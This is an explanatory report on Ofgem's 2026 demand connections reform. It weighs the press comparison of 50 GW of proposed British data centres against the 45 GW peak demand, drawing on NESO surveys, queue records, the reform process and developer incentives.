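# Ofgem's 50 GW figure: would proposed data centres exceed Britain's peak electricity demand?

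## What Ofgem said in February 2026, and how projects queue for the grid

Data centres are buildings that house computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A large one in Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales; Northern Ireland has a separate grid) needs a contract to draw electricity from the network, and investment in artificial intelligence has set off a rush for these contracts. The best-known figures about it come from *Demand Connections Reform* (2026), a paper issued on 13 February 2026 by Ofgem, the gas and electricity markets regulator. The paper is a "call for input", an early consultation in which a regulator describes its thinking and asks for comments before it proposes any rules. It drew 120 respondents, according to Ofgem's web page for the consultation, *Demand connections reform*.

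In paragraph 2.5 of the paper, Ofgem gave the size of the demand queue, meaning all the projects that have a contract to draw power from the grid but have not yet connected. The queue grew from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Ofgem compared this with Great Britain's peak electricity demand of 45 GW on 11 February 2026, two days before it published the paper. The queue, which includes every kind of large electricity user, was nearly three times that day's peak.

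Two paragraphs later, Ofgem gives a separate figure for data centres. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that balances the grid and runs the connection process, began surveying developers in November 2025. The survey initially identified around 140 data centres, totalling 50 GW. Developers of 71 of these, totalling around 20 GW, reported a final investment decision, which is when a developer commits the money to build. Ofgem did not mention the 45 GW peak in that passage.

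### How the press joined the two figures

Later in February, journalists compared the 50 GW for proposed data centres with Britain's 45 GW peak demand. Milmo and Ambrose (2026) wrote in the Guardian on 24 February, in *New datacentres 'risk doubling national peak power demands'*, that the proposed sites could require 5 GW more than "current average peak demand". They added the word "average"; Ofgem had given the peak of a single day. The Times made the same comparison, according to Data Centre Review's *AI data centre growth could put UK net zero targets under fresh* (2026).

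Some versions were more careful than others. Global Government Forum's *Data centres threaten UK’s ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs* (2026) said the new sites would need more electricity at peak times than the whole of Britain consumes "on some days", which is about right. The same article repeated The Times's description of the 50 GW as "enquiries", which understates it, because NESO had surveyed customers who already held connection agreements. The law firm CMS, in a note on the reforms, attributed the joined comparison to Ofgem's paper itself. The engineering institution IET presented the figures as Ofgem had, setting 125 GW beside 45 GW and keeping the 140 schemes separate.

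The newspapers' comparison of 50 GW with the 45 GW peak is arithmetically correct, and both numbers are Ofgem's. It is also much milder than Ofgem's own comparison, which put the queue at nearly three times the peak, while the newspapers put the data centres at 1.1 times. But "140 data centres could require 50 GW" sounds like a description of 140 operating buildings, whereas Ofgem's comparison is clearly about a queue of contracts. The Guardian's headline about doubling the peak follows if one adds the 50 GW to the 45 GW and gets 95 GW. Ofgem did not forecast this, which would require developers to build every site and all the sites to draw their full capacity when everyone else's use was at its highest.

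### The warning that was Ofgem's own

Ofgem expected "a significant number" of projects in the demand queue to be non-viable, by which it meant unlikely to reach connection, for example because the developer cannot get planning permission or finance.

Projects that will never use any electricity still concern Ofgem because a connection contract holds grid capacity for them. Ofgem's *Summary Decision Document* (2025), which approved an overhaul of the connection process, explains the problem. Network companies must plan new lines and substations for the projects in the queue, and each project keeps its capacity and its place even if it is not progressing. The companies make assumptions about which projects will drop out, but as the queue grows, those assumptions become too uncertain to plan by.

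In February 2026 Ofgem applied the same reasoning to demand. It said non-viable schemes were potentially blocking important ones, including data centres intended for AI Growth Zones, the government's favoured sites for AI infrastructure, and were sending "materially inaccurate signals" about how much network to build. The surge as a whole also risked delaying other users whose connections the country needs for decarbonisation and economic growth.

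Ofgem still read the 71 reported investment decisions as evidence of "a significant volume of mature data centre projects", and 20 GW would be a very large addition to a system that peaked at 45 GW that week. It also described data centre requests as far beyond forecast need and beyond what the system can reasonably support. Ofgem was therefore worried both that much of the demand is not real and that the real part may be more than the grid can take, but it did not estimate how much is real.

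### Power, energy and the two levels of the grid

All of these figures measure power, the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is power over time, and a country's energy use is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A constant demand of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. According to NESO's *Britain’s Energy Explained* (2026), 25 TWh of electricity ran through the network in February 2026, an average of about 37 GW over the month's 672 hours. Demand peaked at 6pm on 3 February, so the day Ofgem chose for its comparison did not have the month's highest demand.

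Engineers size a network for the most power it must carry at any moment, while fuel use and emissions depend on the energy used over the year. A data centre with a 100 MW connection that draws 60 MW on average uses about 0.53 TWh a year, but the network must be able to supply the full 100 MW. That limit is the site's contracted capacity, which can be much more than the site ever uses.

A project can connect to either the transmission system or a distribution network. The transmission system is the high-voltage national grid, which Slaughter and May's *Securing grid access* puts at 275 kilovolts in England and Wales and 132 kilovolts in Scotland. Developers apply to NESO to connect to it. The distribution networks are the regional, lower-voltage systems fed from the transmission system, and developers apply to the local network operator to connect to them. Between November 2024 and June 2025,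 nearly all the growth in the demand queue was in transmission connections. By Ofgem's count, contracts for these rose from 17 GW to 97 GW, while contracts for distribution connections rose from 24 GW to 29 GW.

### From application to energisation

Four kinds of body share responsibility for grid connections. The government sets policy through the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Ofgem licenses the companies involved and approves the rules they work under. NESO takes applications to connect to the transmission system and makes the offers. The network companies own the existing wires and build new ones, with transmission owners covering the national grid and distribution network operators covering the regional networks.

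NESO's *Your Connections journey* sets out the steps for a transmission project, starting with a pre-application meeting. The developer then applies, stating the project's size in megawatts, its location, a rough timetable and the consents it will need, and pays a fee. Since March 2024 the application has also had to include a letter showing that the developer owns the land or is in formal talks with the owner. The transmission owner works out what new equipment the connection requires, and NESO turns the result into an offer. Before the latest reform NESO had three months to make the offer, according to its *Connections Offer Process*, and the applicant then had three more to consider it.

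Once the developer signs, the project is contracted and joins the queue. The developer must then provide securities, which are financial guarantees against its obligations under the contract. A project that misses the contract's milestones usually gets a new study and a later date, though NESO can in some cases end the agreement. Construction follows planning consent and the final investment decision. About a year before the site is due to open, checks begin against the Grid Code, the technical rules for anything connected to the system. If the site passes, NESO issues a notification that allows energisation, which is when the project connects and can draw power. The project then leaves the queue.

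A developer signs for grid capacity well before it must have planning permission or the money to build. When Ofgem decided against requiring planning consent first, it explained that developers often need details of the grid connection, such as the cable route, before they can submit a planning application. This order explains a good deal about the numbers, because any queue that works this way will contain projects that later fail, including ones that their developers sincerely meant to build.

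### The 2025 reform: "ready" and "needed"

Until 2025 the process was first come, first served, with priority set by the date a developer accepted its offer. It could not keep up with demand for connections. In its decision of 15 April 2025, Ofgem reported 444 GW of new applications across both levels of the grid in the 2023/24 financial year. The system had been connecting about 8 GW a year. New offers to both generators and users of power had connection dates as late as the 2040s.

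Ofgem therefore approved a new process designed by NESO, known as TMO4+, which NESO applied to the existing queue and to new applicants. A power station, wind farm or battery now had to be "ready" and "needed". For most projects, "ready" means holding exclusive rights to the land and then moving the planning application forward within a set time. "Needed" means fitting within the capacities in the Clean Power 2030 Action Plan, the government's plan for the country's mix of generation and storage by 2030 and 2035.

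A project that passes receives a Gate 2 offer, which can secure a confirmed connection date and point and a position in the queue, according to NESO's *About Connections Reform*. NESO's *Understanding your offer and the support available to you* warns that the developer has 90 calendar days to accept, or the project drops to Gate 1. A Gate 1 offer gives only an indicative date and place, and the developer must apply again later. PV Tech's *UK's grid reform separates viable projects from zombies* quotes one developer as saying that projects in Gate 1 "essentially do not exist as far as the system operator is concerned". In December 2025, NESO announced that it had put 283 GW of projects into Gate 2 and 216 GW into Gate 1.

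Projects that only use electricity got easier terms. Ofgem automatically deemed all of them "needed", so a data centre at transmission level had only to be "ready". Demand projects at distribution level stayed outside the reform. Ofgem reasoned that access to the power system is a fundamental interest of consumers and that faster connections support growth. With hindsight the choice looks strange, because Ofgem had good evidence that readiness was a weak filter. In the summer of 2024 NESO had asked developers how far along they were, and found that a readiness test alone would leave a queue of about 409 GW, far more than the system needed, which is why the "needed" test exists. Ofgem also recorded concern that most developers of generation and storage could easily meet the land rights requirement. But the demand queue stood at 41 GW in November 2024, and the alarm at the time was about surplus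 batteries and solar farms.

By February 2026 Ofgem had concluded that leaving demand unrestricted had "unintentionally led to what appears to be excessive growth in the demand queue". "Led to" is probably too strong. The surge began about five months before Ofgem approved the reform, and the old process had no test of need for any project. The distribution queue, where demand faced neither test, grew by no more than about 5 GW. The exemption seems to have left the growth unchecked rather than started it. It clearly affected the outcome, though. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reports in *UK energy regulators advance grid connections reforms* that the new pipeline kept all 99 GW of "ready" demand at transmission level, with only around 13 GW prioritised for 2030.

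Ofgem says that most of the 140 data centres are "likely to receive a Gate 2 offer". For a data centre, such an offer means that the project has land and must then submit a planning application. It does not mean that the project has a place in the national plan, as it would for a wind farm, and it is not evidence of a customer or finance.

### Curate, Plan and Connect

Ofgem described three connected problems with the queue. First, it is large and growing, and contains many projects that are probably non-viable. Second, many well-advanced projects cannot connect quickly enough, partly because of the non-viable ones and partly because new lines and power stations take years to build. (techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* mentions waits of up to eight years.) Third, there is no mechanism for moving a strategically important project up the queue.

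The proposed answer has three strands, each with its own lead:

- Curate, under Ofgem, would tighten the conditions for entering and staying in the queue, so that only viable projects hold places.
- Plan, under the government, would give priority to strategic projects and produce a national plan for data centres.
- Connect, which Ofgem, NESO and the government share, would speed up physical connections and keep the system secure as very large users join it.

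Curate comes first. Most of its early measures apply only to data centres, but one, an update to the rules on securities, would cover all demand projects at transmission level. Ofgem said that if Curate and Connect work well, a less stringent version of Plan may be enough. It intends to apply the changes to projects that already have contracts, so some developers may have to meet new conditions to keep their contracts. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 makes that easier by allowing the energy secretary or Ofgem to amend licences, industry codes and individual connection agreements directly. Ofgem expects to rely mainly on those powers, after further consultation.

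Ofgem published its detailed proposals for the first strand on 29 July in *Curate* (2026). By then the 50 GW figure was out of date. That month Ofgem put the data centres in the queue at around 73 GW. Its December figure was 75.8 GW across 373 projects, as quoted for the campaign group Foxglove in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026).

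## Developer surveys: where 140 projects and 50 GW come from

The 140 data centres and 50 GW come from forms that developers filled in at the end of 2025. On 6 November NESO began writing to every customer with an agreement to draw power directly from the transmission system. It also wrote to generators whose agreements included some demand on the same site. The invitation, NESO's *Demand Queue Call for Input (CFI)* (2025), asked for one form per project by 5 December, but replying was voluntary. The form covered the project's connection, timetable, finances and progress.

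NESO published the full results the following March, a month after Ofgem quoted the headline numbers, in its *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026). NESO received 243 responses and could link 229 of them to its own records. Together they came to 92.9 GW. Data centres made up 50.8 GW of this, energy storage 21.0 GW, and electrolysers (plants that use electricity to make hydrogen) 15.4 GW. Ports, factories, carbon capture and everything else came to less than 6 GW.

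NESO put data centres at 55% of the capacity in the responses, but that total includes storage, which NESO treats as separate from the demand queue. Without storage, their share was about 71%.

The number of data centres depends on how one counts. NESO's table lists 152 "project phases", and a site that opens in stages can appear more than once. Its results on investment decisions cover 148 data centre projects. Ofgem wrote "around 140" and counted 229 responses in total, so it probably left out the responses that NESO could not link. The total capacities also differ slightly (the 148 projects add up to 51,188 MW), but all are about 50 GW.

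A larger problem is that about 16 GW of the responses, 17% of the total for all technologies, had too little data for NESO to match them to a project in its connections database, so it could not assign them to a region. NESO did not say how much of this was data centres. A response without a matching record may be genuine but have the wrong reference number. Even so, nobody can compare its megawatts with a contract or rule out a duplicate. If the 16 GW came from the same 14 responses that NESO could not link, those projects would average more than 1.1 GW each, three times the survey average, and would be the first to check.

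The 50 GW figure was too low as a count of contracts, though, because it left out developers who did not reply and those connecting only to the regional distribution networks, whom NESO had not written to. Ofgem's later figure of 73 GW covers both the transmission and distribution networks. Ofgem had data on 14.1 GW of data centres at distribution level, which leaves roughly 59 GW with transmission connections, so the replies seem to have covered most of the transmission-connected capacity.

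### What developers reported

NESO asked developers whether each project had "financial commitment" with evidence of a final investment decision. For data centres, developers answered yes for 71 projects totalling 21,598 MW and no for 77 totalling 29,590 MW. Projects with a reported decision made up 48% of the total by number but 42% by capacity, because those without one were larger on average, at 384 MW against 304 MW.

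Only 32% of the data centre projects had secured an off-taker, the company that will use or lease the computing capacity. Of the rest, some were still negotiating, and some said their customer was waiting for a firm grid connection date.

NESO reported results on planning permission, connection dates and flexibility only for all project types combined. Most projects had neither full nor outline planning permission, though a "notable proportion" had applied or already had consent. Connection dates typically ranged from 2027 to 2035, and around 40% of projects were under strong pressure to connect before 2030. So even if developers built everything, the 50 GW would connect over most of a decade.

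When asked, 81% of projects said they would accept a different kind of connection in return for an earlier date. The options included a phased connection, where the site gets its capacity in stages, and a non-firm one, where the network can limit the supply at certain times. As NESO reports it, the question set no terms, such as how often a site might lose power or for how long. The answer is good evidence that developers want to connect sooner, but it doesn't show whether data centres can cut their use on request. A later section covers operating trials that test this.

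NESO's commentary on one of these results contradicts its own chart. According to the text, "a significant majority" of all projects, representing most of the demand, had reached financial commitment. In the chart, developers answered yes for 94 projects (27,726 MW) and no for 149 (64,274 MW). The chart is almost certainly right, since Ofgem used its count of 71 data centres.

### More investment decisions than customers

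A final investment decision should be strong evidence that a project is real, and Ofgem treated the 71 reported decisions as such. But 48% of the data centre projects claimed to have made one, while only 32% had a customer.

NESO did not publish how many projects had both a customer and an investment decision, but the two percentages set limits. About 47 of the 148 projects (32%) had a customer, so at most 47 or so had both. Even then, about 24 of the 71 projects with an investment decision, a third, would have committed the money without a customer, and the true number could be higher. If the 47 were of average size for the group reporting a decision, they would total roughly 14 GW, far below 50 GW.

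Developers can have legitimate reasons to invest without a customer. A large technology company that builds for its own use does not need an outside customer, and some respondents described the developer or operator as the off-taker. According to Ofgem, co-location providers, which run data centres and rent out space in them, differ in whether they find a customer before they start developing a site.

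This seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. When Ofgem designed its own checks in July 2026, it proposed that developers who intend to lease or sell a site should show a binding customer contract before the final investment decision. It thought a project should ordinarily be able to show customer demand by then.

The timing also makes it odd that 71 developers would already have committed the money to build. Developers answered the survey in November and early December 2025, while NESO was still sorting the queue, so they did not yet have their offers under the reformed process. NESO reported that many customers were holding back until they saw a firm connection date.

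A simpler explanation is that developers understood the question in different ways. "Financial commitment" could mean that the money for construction is in place, or that a backer has agreed to pay for land and design work. The question mentioned evidence, but NESO did not report checking any.

The answers from other industries point the same way. Subtracting the data centres from NESO's totals gives the following comparison.

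| Reported a final investment decision? | Data centres | All other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 71 projects (21.6 GW) | 23 projects (6.1 GW) |
| No | 77 projects (29.6 GW) | 72 projects (34.7 GW) |
| Share answering yes, by number | 48% | 24% |
| Share answering yes, by capacity | 42% | 15% |

Data centre developers claimed to have made an investment decision twice as often as everyone else. Perhaps they are further ahead, since there is far more money in AI than in hydrogen. But in July 2026 Ofgem wrote that there was no evidence that data centres had a smaller share of non-viable and speculative applications than other sectors. The survey would have been such evidence if taken at face value, so Ofgem does not seem to have given the 71 claims much weight by then.

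### Why a developer would want to look ready

Developers had good reason to present their projects well. The first benefit NESO listed for replying was to make sure that a project's "readiness and viability are correctly reflected" in assessments of the queue. Another was the chance to identify viable projects that could connect sooner. The law firm Foot Anstey also told developers, in *Here we go again* (2025), that replying would help get their project's readiness and viability identified.

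Developers also knew that tests might follow. In guidance issued on the day the survey opened, Ofgem (2025) said it was considering whether some sectors needed their own requirements, so that viable projects could demonstrate their maturity and move through the queue. A developer who read both the survey and the guidance would have concluded that projects would soon be sorted, and that it was better to be classed as viable.

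A place in the queue is also valuable. Ofgem explains that land is worth much more once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some developers never intend to build. They assemble several sites and need to sell only one or a few to make a sufficient return, so a reputation for being nearly ready is part of what they sell.

Developers could all answer accurately and the total could still be several times what anyone meant to build. Suppose a developer holds five sites, expects to build on one, and does not yet know which. NESO asked for a separate form for each project, so the developer could truthfully describe five viable schemes. Ofgem also notes that many parties are developing data centres for a comparatively small number of end users, and one technology company talking to four developers could appear on four forms as "negotiations underway".

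Who chose to reply probably skews the results in the same direction. NESO said the responses were heavily weighted towards projects in Gate 2, and took this to mean that most of the capacity was in more mature projects. But a data centre can reach Gate 2 with little more than rights to the land. The survey was also voluntary, and developers with dormant schemes had little reason to answer it. The shares reporting a customer or an investment decision are therefore probably higher than they would be across the whole queue.

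Developers of 77 data centres told the system operator that they had not made an investment decision. These answers are easier to trust than claims to have made one, because such a claim would have helped the developers at the time. So one can be fairly confident that at least 29.6 GW of the 50 GW had no committed money behind it at the end of 2025.

When developers without a customer say that customers are waiting for a grid date, they are also asking for an earlier date. NESO accepted the argument, writing that timely grid offers were "essential to unlocking further investment and delivery". This may well be true, but it creates a circular problem in which the customer waits for the connection while the regulator looks for a customer before trusting the project with a connection. Developers raised this problem when Ofgem asked about requiring proof of a customer.

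On its last slide, NESO called the survey results "indicative only" and said that they represent "developer intent, not confirmed deliverability". It still had to check them against its connection data before anyone drew policy conclusions. NESO gave this warning in March, but Ofgem had already published the 50 GW figure in February as an initial finding, without such a blunt warning. By June Ofgem was using the survey more carefully. It cited the results in the background to its *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) for the "strength of connection interest" from data centres, which fairly describes what NESO had measured.

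### The compulsory request of March 2026

In March, NESO went back to the same two groups of customers, this time using its statutory powers to gather information. Its *Demand Information Request Notice (IRN)* required every relevant customer to give a complete and accurate response for each project by 13 April. NESO asked in more detail about readiness, risks to delivery and future plans, partly to help Ofgem design a financial charge on data centres. Ofgem later used the building costs that developers reported in calculating that charge.

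Making a survey compulsory works best against non-response. A developer that ignored the first survey, perhaps because it had no progress to report, was legally required to answer the second. A structured form also makes it less likely that two developers will mean different things by the same answer, and the duty to be accurate should discourage the more optimistic answers.

NESO also promised to keep the answers confidential and not to use them "to disadvantage any individual project". This was probably wise, since a developer who fears losing a place in the queue has a strong reason to exaggerate. But it also means that if a developer admits a project has no customer, no money and no prospect of planning permission, NESO cannot use that answer to remove the project from the queue. Even with the promise, developers as a group had an interest in the results, because Ofgem would use them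 to decide how strict the new rules should be.

The distribution network companies also asked projects in their own queues for similar information that month, and NESO combined the results. Replying to the companies was voluntary, so the November survey's weakness remains for this part of the queue: any developer with an embarrassing project could choose not to reply.

Ofgem has published only part of the responses. Its July consultation gives building cost estimates from 150 data centre projects in the compulsory request and 50 in the voluntary one. These counts cover only usable cost figures, so more developers may have replied. Still, 150 is hardly more than the 148 data centres in the original survey. Across the two exercises, Ofgem has cost estimates for only 9 of the 47 data centres of 10 to 50 MW in the queue. It has estimates for 19 of the 40 projects of 500 MW or more, which matter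 more to the total. Ofgem may have removed some of the others as outliers, and some developers may not have had an estimate to give, which would be informative about a site that size.

Ofgem set out its case for reform in the same paper but gave no new count of investment decisions or customers, so the figures of 71 projects and 32% are still the best available. They come from the weaker of the two exercises.

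A legal duty cannot make a forecast reliable. A developer can state accurately whether it has signed a contract, but it may not know whether it will find a customer by 2029 or which of five possible sites it will build on, so an honest answer can turn out to be wrong. Checking even the factual answers requires documents or an outside source. Ofgem compared the responses with public records at Companies House, the UK's register of companies, which can help to establish who is behind a project and whether the company has real assets or operations. But many developers set up a separate company for each data centre, and the accounts of a company formed last year to hold one site contain little information about how much money its parent would invest.

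Since 1 June, distribution network companies have required anyone applying for a connection of 5 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly 5 MW) to supply a minimum set of information with the application, under the Energy Networks Association's *New Minimum Information Requirements for Distribution Demand Connections (≥5 MVA)* (2026). Ofgem asked for this in November 2025 so that applicants would give better evidence of how mature their projects were. For both transmission and distribution projects, including those already in the queue, Ofgem decided against new entry tests and proposed to ask for documents at set stages of development instead.

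## Connection records: how large the queue is and who is in it

Connection records avoid the main weakness of the surveys, because a contract exists whether or not its holder answers a questionnaire. But NESO and the regional network companies hold the contracts, and neither NESO nor Ofgem has published a full list. Each total therefore depends on who counted and which contracts they could see.

The figure for the whole queue comes from the Energy Networks Association, the trade body for the network companies. Ofgem used it in *Our response to the recent surge in demand connection applications* (2025), the letter it issued on the day NESO opened its survey. The queue grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, and transmission contracts account for about 80 GW of that growth. Distribution networks held more than half of the queue before the surge and less than a quarter of it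 by June 2025.

In a press release on 29 July 2026, Ofgem described this as a surge in "applications", but the figures count contracted offers, a stricter measure. Under the old process, a developer might sign six months after applying, so some of the contracts in the June 2025 total probably began as applications in 2024.

The transmission total then barely changed. On 8 December 2025, NESO announced 99 GW of transmission-connected demand in its reformed pipeline, compared with 97 GW in June. In July 2026, Ofgem was still quoting 125 GW for the whole queue, a figure that was by then 13 months old.

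### Reconciling the published totals

Ofgem and NESO have published several other totals, which are easy to confuse.

| Total | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 125 GW | November 2025 | All demand contracts on both networks, as of June 2025 |
| 99 GW | December 2025 | All "ready" demand at transmission level |
| 50 GW, around 140 projects | February 2026 | Data centres in NESO's voluntary survey of transmission customers |
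| 20 GW | March 2026 | "Transmission Connected Demand" in NESO's datasets |
| 73 GW, around 315 projects | July 2026 | Data centres on both networks |
| "At least 80 GW" | July 2026 | Data centres, according to Ofgem's press release |
| 75.8 GW, 373 projects | December 2026 | Data centres that Ofgem has identified in the queue |

Most of the difference between the 50 GW reported in February and the 73 GW reported in July comes from distribution projects and non-respondents that the survey missed, rather than from growth in demand over those five months. The higher figure comes from NESO's written evidence to the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, which gave 72.8 GW of data centre requests, based on data NESO collected from the network operators in 2025, the year of the survey. Nearly 59 GW of this was at transmission level, in 173 projects.

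In an analysis of 7 December 2026, quoted by Campbell, Ofgem put the "identified data centre connections queue" at 75.8 GW across 373 projects. This figure is harder to interpret, because the queue had 58 more projects than in July but less than 3 GW more capacity. Some large projects probably left or shrank while others joined, and Ofgem probably also found data centres it had previously missed. If no project had left or shrunk, the new ones would average about 48 MW, against 232 MW for those already in the queue in July.

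The queue could include data centres that nobody has identified. Subtracting the 59 GW of data centres from the 97 GW of transmission contracts leaves 38 GW for everything else. Ofgem says the rest of the demand queue is mainly electrolysers, industry and transport, but NESO's survey found only about 21 GW of demand other than data centres and storage. The other 17 GW may belong to developers who did not reply, or some of it may be data centres under another label. This calculation is rough because the dates of the figures do not match exactly.

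The same records show that Ofgem was right to say data centres drove most of the surge. In November 2024 the whole transmission queue was only 17 GW. Even if all of that was data centres, at least 42 GW of the 59 GW of data centres must have joined since, which is just over half of the 80 GW rise. If all 59 GW are new, they account for about three-quarters of the rise.

However, the press release said that data centres accounted for "at least 80GWs" of the increase. Further down, it gives the consultation's figure of around 73 GW and does not explain the difference. The two figures cannot both be right, because a queue with 73 GW of data centres cannot have grown by 80 GW of them. Transmission contracts of all kinds grew by a total of 80 GW over the period, and the drafter may have attributed all of it to data centres. Bambridge (2026), in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’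 data centers*, used the larger figure, reporting that at least 80 GW of the 125 GW queue was data centres.

The 20 GW figure comes from NESO's (2026) reply of 18 March to a request for a list of transmission-connected demand sites. NESO gave it as the approximate total of "Transmission Connected Demand" in the queue and warned that it might change substantially once work on categorising demand was complete. Three months earlier, NESO had announced 99 GW for what seems to be the same category. It did not explain the difference, but the 20 GW may cover only projects filed under that exact label, with the rest filed under others, such as power stations that include demand on the same site. Developers of about 20 GW of data centres also reported an investment decision, but the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

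### Capacity due by 2030

Only 8.2 GW, or 11%, of the identified data centre capacity is due to connect by 2030, according to the December analysis. This is consistent with techUK's report that only around 13 GW of transmission-level demand of all kinds has priority for 2030 in the reformed pipeline. In NESO's survey, around 40% of all projects were under strong pressure to connect before 2030, so many developers will not get the dates they want.

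The other 67.6 GW has later dates, and the requests in NESO's evidence run to 2039. Developers of these later projects have years to find a customer, sell the site or give up.

### No single register

NESO does not keep a single register of demand connections. NESO (2025) told one requester in December that the data are spread across several sources, including the contracts themselves, and would take considerable time to extract, review and consolidate. In the March reply, it explained that the industry code for the transmission system requires it to keep a register of generation connections but not of demand connections. It refused both requests as too burdensome, but said it was considering a demand register.

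As a result, anyone can look up a wind farm's transmission capacity, but not necessarily a data centre's, even if it is a hundred times the size of a typical existing data centre. NESO publishes a list of projects that applied for Gate 2, but it includes only those whose developers agreed to be listed. NESO told the requester that the Utilities Act 2000 makes it a criminal offence, with some exceptions, to disclose information obtained under the Act about particular developers.

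Outsiders therefore cannot check the totals for duplicates or for several projects under common ownership. Ofgem is better placed to do so because it has the project-level answers to NESO's compulsory request. But it has assembled its picture of the queue from two surveys, the compulsory request and separate totals from the transmission and distribution queues. In July it said it was working with NESO and the network companies to collect data regularly.

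### Forty projects with 43% of the capacity

Ofgem's July consultation sorts the 73 GW by the contracted capacity of each project. The averages in the last column follow from its figures.

| Contracted capacity | Projects | Total | Share of capacity | Average project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 MW | 0.1% | 7 MW |
| 10 to 50 MW | 47 | 1,370 MW | 1.9% | 29 MW |
| 50 to 100 MW | 51 | 3,492 MW | 4.8% | 68 MW |
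| 100 to 500 MW | 166 | 36,632 MW | 50.2% | 221 MW |
| 500 MW or more | 40 | 31,408 MW | 43.0% | 785 MW |

The 40 projects of 500 MW or more make up about one in eight projects but account for 43% of the capacity. Together with the 166 projects between 100 MW and 500 MW, they account for 93%. The largest project, at 1,500 MW, has more capacity than the 58 smallest combined.

Existing data centres are much smaller. NESO told the committee that the average data centre in Great Britain was 12 MW in 2025, and that almost all were on the distribution networks. NESO sees the move to larger sites as a sign of growing demand from AI and cloud services. That is plausible, but developers who hope to sell a site also have a reason to request plenty of capacity, because they do not yet know what the buyer will need.

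The number of projects is a poor guide to future demand because so few contracts hold so much of the capacity. The queue would lose nearly 16 GW if half of the 40 largest projects dropped out, but less than 5 GW if all 109 projects below 100 MW did. An estimate of how much of the queue is real should start with those 40 contracts, all of which are at transmission level.

Ofgem also considered whether the whole queue could be funded. At an average building cost of £9.5 million per MW, it would cost £693 billion, or around 23% of the UK's GDP in 2025. Ofgem compared this with a February 2026 Bloomberg report that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide. The comparison makes the queue look less plausible than it is, because the $650 billion is for a single year. If developers spread the £693 billion evenly from 2026 to 2039, they would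 spend about £50 billion a year, which is still a very large sum for one country but does not show on its own that the projects are impossible.

### Batteries that became data centres

Ofgem found that between May 2024 and August 2025, developers of at least 9 GW of data centres in the transmission queue, about 15% of the 59 GW, had changed their connection requests from batteries to data centres.

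Developers had proposed far more batteries than the government's plan called for, and the reform cut 153 GW of battery projects from the queue, according to Energy-Storage.news, in *UK* (2025). NESO's *Connections Reform Results* explains that no new batteries can be added unless more than 55 GW of the accepted ones leave, a future national plan raises the limit by more than 55 GW, or the project qualifies for special protection. Data centres faced no such limit, because demand projects were exempt from the "needed" test. A developer with land, a grid connection and a surplus battery project could therefore improve its chances by proposing a data centre instead. The law firm Foot Anstey, in *How the Demand Connections' reform will impact data centre development*, also links the recent interest in data centres partly to battery developers looking for a more viable option.

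The conversions Ofgem counted came before NESO announced the results in December 2025, but the surplus of batteries was already known. Several stakeholders told Ofgem that more battery projects were likely to convert when NESO next opens for applications.

Conversions also account for part of the surge. NESO counts storage separately from the demand queue, so when a battery project becomes a data centre, the queue can grow without anyone proposing a new site. The 9 GW may make up roughly a tenth of the 80 GW rise in transmission contracts.

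A converted project can be genuine, but its developer first chose the site for a battery. Data centres have other requirements, and NESO mentions telecoms and water among the factors that influence where they go.

The true figure could be well above 9 GW. When someone asked for the number of conversions, NESO (2026) replied on 23 March that it did not record them centrally. It files each request to change a connection as either "Demand" or "Generation & Demand", and any mention of a battery or a data centre is likely to be in the technical appendices. More than 200 projects with some demand had made over 300 such requests. NESO declined to read them all because it estimated that this would take more than 150 hours. That is about a month's work for one person, and it seems worth doing to find out how much of the queue has changed its purpose.

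### Why a place is worth holding

Ofgem describes the cost of entering the queue as very low, because it has traditionally covered only network studies and administration. In return, the developer gets the right to connect, with no obligation to build. In finance this is called an option, and it can be valuable even if the holder will probably never use it.

The value comes mainly from the higher price of land with planning permission and a grid connection, and the connection is often scarcer. The industry uses "speed to power" to mean the time between deciding to build a data centre and having enough electricity to run its computers. Ofgem calls this a significant constraint on data centres worldwide, so buyers have good reason to pay for a site with an early connection date.

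Suppose, for illustration, that applying for and holding a place in the queue costs £200,000, and that a site with power and planning permission sells for £10 million more than it would without them. One sale would cover the cost of 50 places. Leaving aside the cost of getting planning permission, a developer would make money on average if each site had more than a 2% chance of success. A developer can therefore profit even if most of its projects fail.

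Developers who intend to build also have reason to apply more than once, because they may fail to get the land, planning permission or grid connection at any one site. IET's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections* attributes speculative booking to the long waits under the first-come, first-served system. Each extra application makes grid capacity scarcer, which raises the value of existing queue places and encourages more developers to apply.

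A place in the queue is not free, however. In its February paper, Ofgem acknowledged that demand projects had to provide higher upfront securities than generators. In July it still described securing and keeping a place as "relatively inexpensive", presumably compared with what a connected site is worth. Ofgem's critics do not seem to dispute the basic point. In *Datacentre connections* (2026), the consultancy Frontier Economics argues that Ofgem's proposed fee could create a new problem, but agrees that firm connections are increasingly valuable and that projects with little prospect of being built should not hold capacity for years.

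### Five types of developer

Ofgem's analysis points to five main types of developer in the queue, which differ in how much of a project they expect to do themselves.

Independent landowners own a site or hold rights over it. They try to obtain planning permission and a grid connection, often with help from advisers, and then look for an investor or developer to take over. Powered land developers are property, infrastructure and project development firms whose business is to find land, secure permission and a connection for it, and sell the package. Some also work on renewable energy.

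Energy and infrastructure developers, which come from related industries, use their own land or find it through others. They aim to develop a combined power and data centre project jointly with a company that will operate it. Co-location providers develop their data centres themselves or buy land or projects from others. Hyperscalers, the largest technology companies, need data centres for their own cloud and AI services. They build some themselves, buy sites or projects from landowners and powered land developers, and generally also rent from co-location providers.

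A project can therefore have several owners before anyone installs a server, and the company that signs the connection contract may not plan to operate a data centre. This makes Ofgem's definition of a speculative project awkward to apply, because it includes any project whose developer does not appear to have a credible intention and ability to take it through to energisation. Read literally, the definition would cover projects from many powered land developers, who sell before that point, even if the buyer then builds quickly.

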